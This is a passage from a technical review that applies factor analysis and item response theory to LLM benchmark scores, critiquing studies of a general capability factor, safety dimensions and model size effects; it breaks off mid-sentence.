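Federiakin (2025), in *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology*, started from a simpler theory, that all the benchmarks on the Open LLM Leaderboard measure one ability. The first version of the leaderboard supplied scores for 3,792 LLMs on HellaSwag, WinoGrande, MMLU, GSM8K, ARC and TruthfulQA. ARC consists of grade-school science questions, and TruthfulQA of questions that people often get wrong because of misconceptions.

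All the loadings were high, from 0.65 for TruthfulQA to 0.997 for ARC, but the model fitted badly, with an RMSEA of 0.304 and a TLI of 0.836. Federiakin then added residual covariances one at a time, choosing the largest modification index at each step. The first gave a correlation of −0.56 between the residuals of HellaSwag and TruthfulQA, and the second gave 0.40 between those of MMLU and GSM8K. With both added, the RMSEA fell to 0.209, which is still poor. A third addition, between WinoGrande and ARC, gave ARC a negative residual variance, so Federiakin stopped at two. ARC had almost no residual variance to begin with, so the "general" factor in this model is practically the same as the ARC score.

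In the revised model, LLMs that do well on HellaSwag still tend to do well on TruthfulQA, despite the negative residual correlation between the two benchmarks. The model implies a correlation of about 0.46 between them, where the factor alone would imply 0.61. Federiakin suggests that the residual correlation is negative because the plausible answer, which HellaSwag rewards, sometimes conflicts with the true one. That is possible, but the ceiling on HellaSwag scores could also have distorted the correlation. Federiakin attributes the positive residual correlation to the mathematics and science questions in MMLU, an explanation that is easier to accept.

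The leaderboard's second version replaced all six benchmarks. It covered 1,543 LLMs when Federiakin downloaded it, and its benchmarks were IFEval, BBH, difficult MATH problems, GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MuSR, a set of puzzles in the form of long stories. Federiakin analysed these scores both as raw values and after a correction for guessing on four of the benchmarks. One factor fitted better than before, with an RMSEA of 0.134 for raw scores and 0.092 for corrected ones. Reaching a good fit took five residual covariances in one case and four in the other:

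| Pair | Residual correlation, raw | Residual correlation, corrected |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA and MuSR | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| IFEval and MuSR | −0.16 | −0.11 |
| IFEval and GPQA | −0.21 | not added |
| MATH and MMLU-Pro | 0.21 | not added |
| IFEval and MATH | 0.12 | not added |
| BBH and MuSR | not added | 0.23 |
| GPQA and MMLU-Pro | not added | 0.18 |

Only two of the seven pairs appear in both columns, even though the LLMs and their answers are the same. The correction also lowered GPQA's loading in the initial model from 0.85 to 0.65. Federiakin offers an explanation for each pair, such as a need for multi-step reasoning in both BBH and MuSR, but the explanations for covariances that depend on the scoring rule need more support.

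### Would more factors be futile?

Federiakin argues that adding factors to the first leaderboard's model would be "futile" because factors need a theory behind them, and because the loadings on the single factor are so high that any further factors would correlate almost perfectly.

The second reason doesn't hold. Suppose six benchmarks measure two abilities that correlate 0.8, with three benchmarks for each ability and every loading equal to 0.9. A one-factor model gives all six benchmarks a loading of about 0.84, and its RMSEA in a large sample is about 0.30. Federiakin's first model has similar values, with an average loading of 0.87 and an RMSEA of 0.304. High loadings on one factor can therefore occur when benchmarks measure clearly distinct abilities, although the similarity doesn't prove that the leaderboard measures two abilities.

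Federiakin explains the link between MMLU and GSM8K by saying that both depend on mathematical ability. The residual correlation of 0.40 adds about 0.11 to the correlation between the two benchmarks. A mathematics factor on which both load 0.33 would add the same amount, because a group factor with two indicators is equivalent to a residual covariance. The data can't show whether the covariance comes from mathematical ability, a shared answer format or overlapping training data.

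The main obstacle is the small number of indicators. Six benchmarks give 21 variances and covariances, and one factor uses 12 parameters, which leaves nine constraints. Those were enough to reject a single factor here, but each residual covariance added to the model uses up one of them, and the final model for raw scores on the second leaderboard has only four left. An ability that only one benchmark measures also can't be modeled as a separate factor. MATH is the only mathematics benchmark among the second six, and about 70% of its variance is residual. Much of that may be real mathematical ability, but in a one-factor model it looks the same as noise.

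Federiakin recommends replacing benchmark totals with scores for separate tasks, which would help with this problem. BBH has 23 tasks, MMLU-Pro covers 14 subject areas and MATH covers seven. Several MMLU-Pro areas could share factors with parts of other benchmarks, which would let researchers separate the effect of a subject from the effect of a benchmark's format.

### Larger sets of frontier benchmarks

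Two exploratory studies from 2026 use scores from Artificial Analysis, which runs its benchmarks under uniform conditions. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, the study of 156 LLMs described earlier, uses benchmarks of programming, mathematics, science, long documents, instruction following and software tool use. GPQA Diamond has the highest loading on the single factor, 0.94, and Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, has the lowest, 0.77. Parallel analysis again indicated one factor, but the paper reports no fit index to show how well one factor reproduces the correlations.

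A confirmatory analysis could test one obvious alternative, a model with a group factor for programming. Three of the ten benchmarks involve programming, enough to define the factor: LiveCodeBench, SciCode and Terminal-Bench, which has LLMs complete tasks in a computer's command line. Mathematics has only one dedicated benchmark, the problems from a 2025 school competition, and instruction following also has only one, so neither could have a group factor, even if LLMs do have a distinct ability in that area.

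The same paper reports how ten LLMs scored on picture puzzles in which they had to complete a grid of shapes, the kind of fluid reasoning test that Ilić and Gignac lacked. The scores correlated only 0.09 with the LLMs' average on standard benchmarks, but with ten LLMs the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.6 to 0.7, so the puzzles may be closely related to general ability or not at all.

### When structure and prediction disagree

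*One Capability or Many?* examines whether benchmarks of paid work measure something that academic tests don't. It uses a copy of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard from 6 July 2026. Of the 421 configurations that met its coverage rule, only 96 had scores on all twelve benchmarks. Four of the twelve are "economic": GDPval, which compares the quality of professional work; Terminal-Bench v2.1, which consists of command-line tasks; and τ²-Bench and τ³-Banking, which test how well LLMs use tools to serve simulated customers.

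The study fixed its hypotheses and thresholds in advance. According to its records, the plan preceded the data capture by 59 minutes, although the public deposit came later.

| Hypothesis | Threshold | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| One factor dominates | Over 50% of common variance | 74.5% | Supported |
| That factor follows release date | Date explains at least 30% of it | 50.5% | Supported |
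| Removing the date trend weakens it | Share falls by at least 15 points | 14.9 points | Not met |
| Economic benchmarks form a factor | Each loads at least 0.40 on a factor that parallel analysis keeps | Only one factor kept | Not supported |
| Several factors predict economic scores better than one index | Gain above zero overall and for most of the four | Gain of 0.037, and on three of four | Supported |

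Common variance is the variance that the factors explain. The study calculated the first factor's share of it from a three-factor solution, since a single factor's share would always be 100%. The resulting 74.5% is hard to interpret because it depends on the position of the axes. The squared loadings on the three factors add up to 7.79, 2.34 and 0.32, but the second principal component of the scores has a variance of only 0.91. The second factor must therefore contain some of the variance that nearly all the benchmarks share. Rotating the axes to maximize the first factor's share would raise it to about 90% without changing the fit. The fall of 14.9 points also depends on the position of the axes, and its 95% interval runs from −5.3 to 32.7. With only one configuration per LLM, the fall was 24.1 points, which would have met the threshold.

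Parallel analysis was also a very demanding test of a separate economic factor. The twelve standardised scores have a total variance of 12, and the first component takes up 9.53 of it. To be retained, the second had to exceed 1.57, almost two thirds of the remaining 2.47. If twelve benchmarks measured three abilities, with four benchmarks each and correlations of 0.90 within an ability and 0.75 between abilities, the second component would have a variance of only 0.7, even though the abilities would correlate 0.83 and be clearly distinct. In random data the second component stays above 1 however large the sample is, so this form of parallel analysis would always keep only one factor. In a sample of 96, a confirmatory one-factor model of these hypothetical scores would have a chi-square of about 450 with 54 degrees of freedom, and the analyst would reject it.

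When the study extracted three factors anyway, all four economic benchmarks loaded at least 0.50 on one of them. But that factor isn't specifically economic, because AA-Omniscience, a knowledge test that penalizes wrong answers, loads 0.69 on it, higher than two of the economic benchmarks. Terminal-Bench Hard loads 0.82, although the study counted it as scientific coding and Terminal-Bench v2.1 as economic. Terminal-Bench v2.1 loads 1.01, which may partly reflect what the two versions share. A confirmatory model could let their residuals covary and check whether the other economic benchmarks still load on a common factor. The paper calls for a confirmatory test on a new set of scores.

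The predictive test left out one economic benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven. One version used each LLM's average on those eleven, and the other used three factor scores. The study estimated the factors and the prediction formula on four fifths of the LLMs and measured errors on the remaining fifth, so no LLM contributed to its own prediction. With ridge regression, a linear method that limits the size of the coefficients, the average explained 77% of the variance in the economic scores and the three factors explained 81%.

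The three factors improved predictions with linear methods, but the gain was not specific to economic work. It was slightly larger on average for the eight other benchmarks (0.048) than for the four economic ones (0.037). Part of the economic gain may come from closely related tests, since the other eleven benchmarks always included Terminal-Bench Hard and the remaining economic tests. Leaving out all four economic benchmarks at once would have prevented some of this, but the study didn't do so. Two methods based on decision trees reversed the result, though they predicted less accurately overall.

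The paper concludes that anyone who claims a benchmark is valid should state which kind of test it passed. That is sensible, but the two tests here don't contradict each other. The scores probably have more than one dimension, and parallel analysis was too strict to detect the smaller ones.

### How the choice of indicators shapes the result

The studies differ at least as much in their indicators as in their LLMs:

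| Study | LLMs | Indicators | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 tasks | Three factors |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 tests, nine from MMLU | General factor and one group factor |
| Federiakin, first leaderboard | 3,792 | 6 benchmarks | One factor with two residual covariances, poor fit |
| Federiakin, second leaderboard | 1,543 | 6 benchmarks | One factor with four or five residual covariances |
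| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 benchmarks | One factor |
| *One Capability or Many?* | 96 configurations | 12 benchmarks | One factor by parallel analysis |

The study with the most indicators found the most factors, and *One Capability or Many?* cites another that found eight factors in 44 benchmarks. Both studies had few LLMs and they used different rules for counting factors, so the number of indicators isn't the only explanation. But a small set of benchmarks can hide abilities even with an unlimited sample. In the earlier second-order example, LLMs have four distinct abilities, yet if a researcher picks the best test of each, one factor reproduces all six correlations among the tests exactly, with loadings of 0.81, 0.72, 0.72 and 0.36. With two tests per ability, the separate abilities appear only as residual covariances.

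Leaderboards tend towards the first case because their designers want each benchmark to cover something new. This produces a broad average but a poor test of structure. Ilić and Gignac had the opposite problem. Seven of their tests measured language or knowledge and the other five measured mathematics, so only those groups could appear.

The results also depend on the kind of task. *CogBattery* (2026) gave 54 LLMs tasks from human cognitive testing instead of the usual benchmarks. The first principal component explained only 39% of the variance, and parallel analysis kept two dimensions. Noise isn't the main reason for this low share, since all but one of the tasks had a reliability of at least 0.87. But parallel analysis kept only one dimension when it was run on twelve key scores from the battery instead.

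A fairer test of the rival structures would use at least four benchmarks for each proposed ability, from different makers and in different formats. No leaderboard in these studies includes such a set. Individual items are far more plentiful than benchmarks, but a group factor for one benchmark's items may reflect the benchmark's format or source as well as an ability.

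## Six structures compared on item-level responses

With single items as indicators, every benchmark on the Open LLM Leaderboard can have its own group factor. In the largest study of this kind, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, Hardy and colleagues fit all six structures described earlier to the answers of more than 4,000 LLMs.

### Four hundred draws of items

All the items together would give about 215 million correlations, far too many for any of the models. Hardy and colleagues therefore drew 400 small random sets of items and fitted the six structures to each. They took a fixed number of items from each benchmark, which kept MMLU-Pro, with 11,864 items, from outweighing IFEval, with 531.

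For each set, they also shuffled the benchmark labels and fitted the structures again. Each shuffled group has as many items as the original group, but the items come from all six benchmarks. If a structure fits nearly as well after shuffling, its fit depends little on the real grouping. Shuffling can't affect the one-factor model because it doesn't use the labels.

The table gives each structure's average fit, estimated with a regression that pools the draws and allows for some sets being harder to fit than others. Each shuffled value is the structure's estimate plus the regression's estimate of the effect of shuffling.

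| Structure | CFI, true labels | CFI, shuffled | RMSEA, true labels | RMSEA, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent group factors | 0.344 | 0.113 | 0.090 | 0.105 |
| One general factor | 0.760 | 0.760 | 0.059 | 0.059 |
| Second-order | 0.803 | 0.778 | 0.054 | 0.059 |
| Correlated factors | 0.804 | 0.779 | 0.054 | 0.059 |
| Bifactor | 0.843 | 0.797 | 0.049 | 0.058 |
| Correlated bifactor | 0.886 | 0.869 | 0.043 | 0.049 |

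The current version of the paper corrects a transcription error in an earlier version's overview of RMSEA values. The paper also lists each structure's median CFI across draws. The medians are 0.03 to 0.06 lower than these averages but give nearly the same ranking of the structures.

The model with independent group factors fits worst by a wide margin, so the positive manifold holds for individual items as well as total scores. None of the six structures, not even the correlated bifactor model, reaches the customary CFI threshold of 0.95.

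Some fits are missing from these averages. The regression would contain 4,400 CFI values if all 400 item sets had produced every fit, but it contains only 2,341, along with 2,062 RMSEA values. The paper doesn't explain why. The standard error for the effect of shuffling is about three times as large for the second-order model as for most of the others, so that model probably contributed far fewer fits. If the missing fits are missing because estimation failed, the averages may cover only a favourable selection of item sets.

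### How much of the fit survives shuffling

With true labels, the bifactor model's CFI is 0.083 higher than the one-factor model's (0.843 vs. 0.760). With shuffled labels, it is 0.037 higher (0.797 vs. 0.760), or about 45% of the original difference. The correlated bifactor model's advantage over the one-factor model falls only from 0.126 to 0.109, so about 87% of it remains.

The correlated-factor and second-order models keep 43% and 42% of their leads, so by this measure the bifactor model isn't unusually flexible. But the bifactor model's lead in CFI over the second-order model matters more for choosing between the two. That lead falls from 0.040 to 0.019, so nearly half of it would have appeared with meaningless groups.

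Other indices are more favorable to the bifactor model. After shuffling, it keeps about a third of its lead over the one-factor model on the TLI and the SRMR, and about a tenth on the RMSEA, although rounding makes that last figure uncertain. The correlated bifactor model keeps between 62% and 87% of its lead on all four indices.

Some of the fit that remains after shuffling has sources other than flexibility. If a set has ten items from each benchmark, a shuffled group contains 45 pairs, and about seven still come from the same benchmark by chance. In addition, if the six group factors of the correlated bifactor model correlate perfectly, they merge into one second factor on which every item loads freely, and the grouping no longer matters. The model can then represent any two broad abilities, such as instruction following and everything else. Its good fit under shuffling may therefore mean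 that the answers have more than one broad dimension. Hardy and colleagues conclude that benchmark labels account for only part of what items share beyond the general factor.

### Predicting held-out answers

Hardy and colleagues also estimated factor scores, used them to predict held-out answers, and measured the accuracy of the predictions by AUC and mean absolute error. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received a higher predicted chance of success than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The mean absolute error is the average gap between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). The averages below come from another regression that pools the draws, this time over both estimators, and the medians come from the paper's overview of all its measures.

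| Structure | Average AUC | Median AUC | Average error | Median error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent group factors | 0.900 | 0.90 | 0.250 | 0.25 |
| One general factor | 0.868 | 0.87 | 0.279 | 0.28 |
| Second-order | 0.885 | 0.89 | 0.259 | 0.25 |
| Correlated factors | 0.677 | 0.55 | 0.385 | 0.25 |
| Bifactor | 0.905 | 0.91 | 0.244 | 0.24 |
| Correlated bifactor | 0.718 | 0.58 | 0.357 | 0.24 |

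The bifactor model predicts best, but its average AUC is only 0.005 higher than that of independent group factors, with standard errors of about 0.01. When the regression also accounts for the number of items, all the AUCs rise by about 0.05 and the difference shrinks to 0.001. The bifactor model ranks higher in most individual sets, so its tiny lead is probably real.

This near-tie shows that the test reveals little about structure. Independent group factors imply that benchmarks are uncorrelated, which is plainly wrong, yet they predict almost as well as any other structure. An LLM's answers to some mathematics items contain most of the information needed to predict its answers to others, so a structure can be wrong about how mathematics relates to the other benchmarks and still predict well. A harder test would hide a whole benchmark and predict it from the other five. Predictions from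 independent group factors could then use only the difficulty of the items.

The correlated-factor model's result is hard to believe. The second-order model is a special case of it, and the two fit almost equally well, so they should imply nearly the same correlations and produce nearly the same factor scores. Such a small difference in structure can't explain an AUC of 0.677 for the correlated-factor model and 0.885 for the second-order model. The two measures of accuracy also conflict, since the correlated-factor model's median AUC is hardly better than guessing but its median error equals the second-order model's.

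The correlated bifactor model shows the same conflict, and these are the only two structures in which group factors correlate freely. The likely cause is how the study calculated scores or predictions for such models. The exact fault is unclear because the paper describes this step only briefly, and its printed code shows how to specify and fit the models but not how to predict from them. Until someone repeats the calculation, the poor predictions aren't evidence against correlated abilities.

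### How well each factor can be measured

The reliability of a factor score is the share of its variance that reflects the factor. At a reliability of 0.85, estimated scores correlate about 0.92 with the true factor values, and at 0.25 the correlation is 0.50. The table gives the median reliabilities in the test data.

| Factor | Independent group factors | Bifactor |
|---|---|---|
| General | – | 0.85 |
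| IFEval (instruction following) | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| MATH | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.69 | 0.29 |
| BBH | 0.62 | 0.25 |
| MuSR | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| GPQA | 0.29 | 0.29 |

The first column shows the reliability of each factor when it includes everything the items of one benchmark have in common. The second shows the reliability after the part due to the general factor is removed. IFEval and MATH keep most of their reliability, so LLMs of equal general ability still differ consistently on both. MMLU-Pro and BBH lose more than half of theirs, so what their items have in common is mostly general ability.

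A low value doesn't prove that a benchmark measures nothing of its own, because each draw contained only a small share of its items. If a draw had ten BBH items and a reliability of 0.25, the standard formula for lengthening a test would give a reliability of 0.77 for 100 items of the same quality. A bifactor score for BBH based on a few items would be nearly useless, but the full benchmark has 5,758 items.

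GPQA is unusual because it loses nothing when the general factor is removed. What its items share within these short draws seems to have little to do with general ability. One possible source is a response habit, such as preferring a particular answer position, which could matter on a benchmark where most LLMs score close to chance.

### Links that no structure removes

Hardy and colleagues averaged the expected parameter changes over the draws. These averages show that local independence fails under every structure, because items from different benchmarks have more in common than the factors account for. Even the correlated bifactor model has an SRMR of 0.096, so its implied correlations typically differ from the observed ones by about 0.10.

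The shortfall is least expected in the correlated-factor model, which has a free correlation for each of the 15 pairs of benchmarks and so should match the average strength of the association between each pair. The model must therefore be missing associations between particular items. Hardy and colleagues suggest these come from traits that affect some items in several benchmarks, such as how well an LLM keeps to a required format, how it parses instructions, or which answer options it tends to choose. This is plausible, but the study didn't measure any of these traits.

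The largest error in the opposite direction is between IFEval and MuSR, a set of puzzles written as long stories. All the structures overestimate how closely the two are related. Federiakin's residual correlations between their total scores were also negative, with and without the correction for guessing. The two studies share most of their LLMs, so the second isn't an independent replication, but the pattern appears in both item responses and total scores, and under different scoring rules. Hardy and colleagues suspect that training LLMs to follow instructions has opposite effects on the two benchmarks.

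These leftover correlations between items can make a longer benchmark look more precise than it is. If several items reward the same formatting habit, their scores partly reflect that habit, and counting each item as separate evidence of ability overstates the evidence.

### The case for the bifactor model

Hardy and colleagues recommend the bifactor model even though the correlated bifactor model fits better. They argue that it offers the best balance of fit, prediction, simplicity and ease of interpretation, and include the correlated model only to show how well a very flexible model could perform. They expect the correlated model's advantage in fit to grow with larger sets of items, but would attribute this to its greater capacity to absorb noise.

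The evidence supports parts of this case. With true labels, the bifactor model beats the one-factor, second-order and correlated-factor models on all the usual fit indices. The reliable group factors for IFEval and MATH show that one general factor isn't enough. A general factor is still needed, because independent group factors alone don't explain the correlations between benchmarks.

The evidence is weaker for the bifactor model's assumption that the group factors are uncorrelated. The correlated bifactor model fitted significantly better in every draw and always had the best AIC and BIC. It predicted poorly, but that may be due to a scoring fault. Its weak identification and its fit to shuffled labels are better reasons to set it aside, but they don't show that the group factors are uncorrelated.

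The results also don't establish that general ability acts on items directly, which is what separates the bifactor model from the second-order one. Only about half of the bifactor model's lead in CFI depends on the true labels, and shared formats within benchmarks could produce that half too. The leftover links between items make this explanation more likely. Hardy and colleagues acknowledge that bifactor models of human data tend to exaggerate the general factor and absorb local dependence, and that nobody had checked whether the same happens with LLMs.

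### Subjects within one exam

Humanity's Last Exam sorts its questions into eight subject areas, and leaderboards sometimes report a score for each. In *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE’s Multiple-Choice Subset*, Sharma, Nadela and Matteson tested whether these areas correspond to separate abilities. They used 428 text-only items and 29 LLMs, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Because there were so many more items than LLMs, the tetrachoric correlations were inconsistent with one another, which ruled out a confirmatory factor analysis.

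They turned to item response theory, a family of models closely related to the threshold version of factor analysis. In its common two-parameter form, the probability of a right answer is

P = 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the LLM's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and a is its discrimination, meaning how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. Discrimination corresponds to a factor loading, and the paper converts it to one with λ = a/√(1 + a²).

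From these loadings, Sharma and colleagues calculated an omega hierarchical of 0.998 and concluded that the exam measures a single general reasoning factor. But their formula is

ω = (Σλ)² / [(Σλ)² + Σ(1 − λ²)]

The formula has no term for group factors and treats everything outside the general factor as residual, so it can't detect separate subject abilities. It gives the reliability of the total score if a one-factor model is correct, and that reliability approaches 1 as the number of items grows. If all 428 items loaded only 0.3 on the factor, the formula would still give 0.977.

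Another of their tests represents each item by which LLMs answered it correctly. The subject labels explain 3.5% of the variance in the first three principal components of these response patterns, while random labels would explain about 1.6% on average. The subject labels therefore carry a little information, though perhaps only about which subjects are harder.

Their comparison of item pairs is more informative. After they subtracted the correlations implied by the general factor, items from the same subject correlated only 0.004 more strongly than items from different subjects. This is evidence that subject areas explain little beyond the general factor in this sample, but it can't rule out distinct abilities, because average accuracy was only 17% and lucky guesses would hide much of any difference. The study also excluded eight LLMs, many of them specialised in reasoning, because their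 answers were too incomplete.

### Reasoning and safety together

*BenchMIRT* (2026), from the non-profit research institute Ai2, applies item response theory with several abilities at once. The data cover 100 open-weight LLMs and more than 34,000 items from 16 benchmarks, which are the six from the Open LLM Leaderboard and ten that test safety. The method is exploratory, and it produced two main dimensions, which Ai2 named general reasoning and safety.

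The table shows how strongly some of the benchmark scores correlate with each dimension. The direction of the safety dimension is arbitrary, and LLMs that do better on most safety tests have lower values on it.

| Benchmark | What it tests | General reasoning | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge and problem solving | 0.97 | −0.21 |
| IFEval | Instruction following | 0.72 | −0.34 |
| MATH | Mathematics | 0.70 | −0.41 |
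| HarmBench | Refusing harmful requests | 0.32 | −0.90 |
| XSTest | Refusing harmful but not harmless requests | 0.46 | −0.53 |
| BBQ | Avoiding social stereotypes | 0.85 | −0.06 |
| WMDP | Lacking dangerous knowledge | −0.89 | 0.21 |

The results for BBQ and WMDP provide discriminant evidence that is rare in studies of LLMs. BBQ is included in safety collections, but its scores track reasoning almost exclusively. In one item, a grandson and a grandfather try to book a taxi, and the LLM must keep track of who did what to answer correctly. LLMs score higher on WMDP when they don't know how to cause harm, so more capable LLMs do worse on it.

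A single benchmark can also mix dimensions. Most HarmBench items align with safety, but requests for copyrighted text, such as song lyrics, align with it much less. WildJailbreak combines 2,000 harmful requests with 250 harmless ones, and the harmless ones tend to align with general reasoning. A confirmatory model with one group factor per benchmark would miss these differences between items in the same benchmark.

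The same two dimensions reappeared when Ai2 repeated the analysis from scratch. This shows that the estimation is stable, but the repeat did not use new LLMs. All 100 LLMs date from March 2025 or earlier. Ai2 notes that a different mix of benchmarks could give different dimensions. With only two dimensions, the analysis could not include separate instruction-following or mathematics factors like those in the bifactor model. Such factors could explain why IFEval and MATH correlate less with general reasoning, but there are other possible explanations.

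Ai2 reports that its method predicted 79% of held-out answers correctly, compared with 70% for a rule that used only the LLM's overall score on the benchmark. The rule doesn't account for item difficulty. A one-dimensional model would, so the nine-point gain doesn't show that two dimensions predict better than one.

### More than one kind of safety

Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) found further divisions in a study of safety benchmarks alone, *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*. They collected answers from 192 LLMs to eight benchmarks with 5,255 items, and analyzed the structure using the 134 LLMs with complete scores. They fitted a separate one-dimensional model to each benchmark, which gave every LLM eight ability scores, and then ran an exploratory factor analysis on those scores. This amounts to fitting a correlated-factor model with one factor per benchmark and then analyzing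 the correlations in Ψ.

One factor explained 47% of the variance and fitted very badly, with an RMSEA of 0.32. Two factors explained 69% with a CFI of 0.88, and three explained 77% with a CFI of 0.97. No solution reached a close fit by the RMSEA. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues chose three factors:

- Refusal strictness covers HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and the Adversarial Humanities Benchmark, which all reward refusing harmful requests. OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful, loads in the opposite direction.
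- Truthfulness covers TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer, a set of requests that an LLM should decline.
- Contextual harm covers AdvBench, another set of harmful requests, and a benchmark of health questions.

Refusal strictness correlates 0.65 with contextual harm and 0.01 with truthfulness. The second and third factors are much less secure than the first because each has only two main benchmarks. A confirmatory model that allowed each benchmark only one factor would not reproduce the correlation of −0.56 between the Adversarial Humanities Benchmark and TruthfulQA. It would imply a correlation close to zero, so at least one of the two benchmarks must also depend on something else.

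Fonseca Rivera and colleagues checked the number of dimensions by fitting models with one to four abilities directly to the items. They estimated each model on four fifths of the LLMs and calculated the log probability it gave to the other LLMs' answers. Adding a second ability raised this log probability by 14,718, a third by 6,794 and a fourth by 2,286. The two-ability model had the best BIC. The researchers therefore regard at least two abilities as well established and the third as less certain.

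The improvements on held-out LLMs are better evidence than improvements on the LLMs used for fitting would be, but the study didn't hold out whole families. The full set includes 36 LLMs from Alibaba's Qwen series, so some of the later gains could reflect patterns specific to particular families.

Item estimates are also unstable in samples of this size. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split the LLMs into random halves and picked the 25 AdvBench items with the highest discrimination in one half. In the other half, their discrimination was on average 28% as high. Adding prior assumptions that pull extreme values towards ordinary ones raised the figure to 68%. The estimates for Humanity's Last Exam are probably even less stable, because they come from 29 LLMs and several reached the upper limit the analysts had set.

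Unlike capability scores, safety scores don't form a positive manifold. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench correlate 0.89 with each other, but their correlations with OR-Bench-Hard lie between −0.67 and −0.77, because an LLM that refuses more often scores higher on the first two and lower on the third. The average correlation among all eight benchmarks is 0.10, compared with 0.82 among Krakauer's capability benchmarks. The same statistical methods, applied to the same kinds of LLM, can therefore produce weak and negative correlations when benchmarks reward conflicting behaviour, so the strong general factor in capability scores isn't an automatic result of these methods.

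## What lies behind the general factor

The structures compared so far describe how scores depend on factors, but not why one LLM scores higher on a factor than another. Structural equation models address this by regressing the factors on observed variables, such as an LLM's size. The results narrow down what the general factor, g, could be, but several explanations remain possible.

### Regressing factors on causes

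A regression of one factor on three causes looks like this:

η = γ₁x₁ + γ₂x₂ + u + ζ

Here x₁ is the logarithm of the parameter count, x₂ is 1 for instruction-tuned LLMs and 0 for others, and u is an effect shared by all LLMs from one contributor. Because x₁ is a logarithm, growing from 1 to 10 billion parameters has the same effect in this equation as growing from 10 to 100 billion. Leaderboards have too many contributors to estimate a separate coefficient for each, so the analyst assumes u values follow a normal distribution and estimates its variance. This also partly corrects for the pseudo-replication described earlier.

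The equation has no path from size to any single benchmark. With p benchmarks and m factors, m coefficients have to reproduce p covariances with size, which gives p − m constraints. In the earlier example with loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the benchmarks had to correlate 0.45, 0.40 and 0.35 with size. Suppose that benchmark 3 is a quiz on obscure facts and correlates 0.55 with size instead. The analyst can account for the difference with a direct effect:

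y₃ = 0.7η + 0.2x + ε₃

The larger of two LLMs with the same general ability would then tend to score higher on the quiz, perhaps because it can store more facts. The same quiz score would therefore indicate different abilities in a small LLM and a large one. Alternatively, the factor model may be missing a knowledge factor that grows with size. Separating these explanations would take several knowledge quizzes, because a knowledge factor would make their scores correlate even among LLMs of the same size and general ability.

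### Does size remove the dominant factor?

Kearns argues that the dominant factors in earlier studies, including Ilić and Gignac's general factor, are mostly proxies for model size. To test this, Kearns fitted five exploratory factors to the 19 BBH tasks in four ways, with and without size as a cause and with and without the logit transformation. The degrees of freedom and the first chi-square in the table follow from Kearns's other figures.

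| Scores | Size included | Chi-square | Degrees of freedom | RMSEA | Largest factors' shares of common variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | No | about 2,990 | 86 | 0.088 | 72%, 16% |
| Raw | Yes | 3,615 | 100 | 0.089 | not reported |
| Transformed | No | 1,547 | 86 | 0.062 | 41%, 37%, 14% |
| Transformed | Yes | 2,127 | 100 | 0.068 | 41%, 36%, 14% |

The CFI is 0.968 for the second model, 0.984 for the third and 0.978 for the fourth.

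Kearns compares the first row with the last and concludes that including size shows the dominant factor is illusory, but those rows differ in both the transformation and the inclusion of size. The third and fourth rows differ only in whether size is included, and their shares are almost identical. The transformation had therefore already split the dominant factor without size. The split for raw scores with size is missing, so we can't tell whether including size would split the factor on its own.

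Including size as a cause doesn't remove its influence from the factors either. In the last model, size still explains 38%, 55% and 42% of the variance in scores on the three largest factors. A factor that depends on size can still be an ability, just as vocabulary is an ability even though it grows with a child's age. The term ζ is the part of a factor that remains when size is held constant, and a simpler analysis by Kearns comes closer to measuring it. Kearns fitted an S-shaped curve of log size to each task's scores and correlated the residuals. The average rank correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48, and the variance of the first component fell from 11.7 to 9.3, where each task has a variance of 1.

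If all 19 tasks reflected a single factor, a fall from 0.64 to 0.48 would mean that parameter count explains about 48% of that factor's variance. This is close to the 47% that Kearns found for the dominant factor in the first model. Roughly half of what the tasks have in common is therefore related to parameter count.

Kearns also points out that including size lowers the AIC by 3,295 and the BIC by 3,264 for transformed scores. The comparison is with a model that doesn't use size, so the drop mainly shows that size helps to predict the scores, and is weak evidence that size acts through the factors. The chi-square tests that claim more directly. Five coefficients have to explain 19 covariances with size, which adds 14 constraints. These raise the chi-square by 580, compared with a 5% critical value of 23.7. With 4,395 LLMs, even a small error would be significant, but the RMSEA for these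 constraints alone is 0.096, worse than for the rest of the model. Size probably has direct links to some of the tasks, or five factors are too few.

Kearns interprets the three main factors in the last model as capabilities that emerge one after another with scale. Tasks such as counting objects load on the first factor, which improves even among small LLMs. Tasks such as detecting sarcasm load on the second. Keeping track of shuffled objects loads on the third, which is high mainly in the largest LLMs. Tasks that measured one ability at three levels of difficulty could produce the same sequence, unless the transformation fully corrected for floor and ceiling effects.

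A second experiment tested whether such factors predict an unfamiliar task better than principal components do. Kearns left out one task at a time, estimated the LLMs' capabilities from the other 18, fitted a prediction formula to the lowest 80% of scores on the missing task, and used it to predict the top 20%. The mean squared error averaged 1.16 with factors, 1.47 with components and 3.56 with size alone. Factors did better than components on 12 of the 19 tasks, but the difference wasn't significant (p = 0.637). Kearns's test didn't pair the errors by task, even though both methods predicted the same tasks. Pairing them gives a p-value of about 0.18, and a single task, Temporal sequences, accounts for 70% of the gap. The components also came from raw scores and the factors from transformed ones, so the transformation could again be responsible for any real advantage. The advantage of both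 methods over size alone is clearer, and it shows that scores on other tasks contain a lot of information about an LLM that its parameter count doesn't.

### Separate slopes for g and each benchmark

Hardy and colleagues regressed all seven factors of their bifactor model on size, type of tuning and contributor at once. Because the measurement part works on single items, the chance of a right answer is

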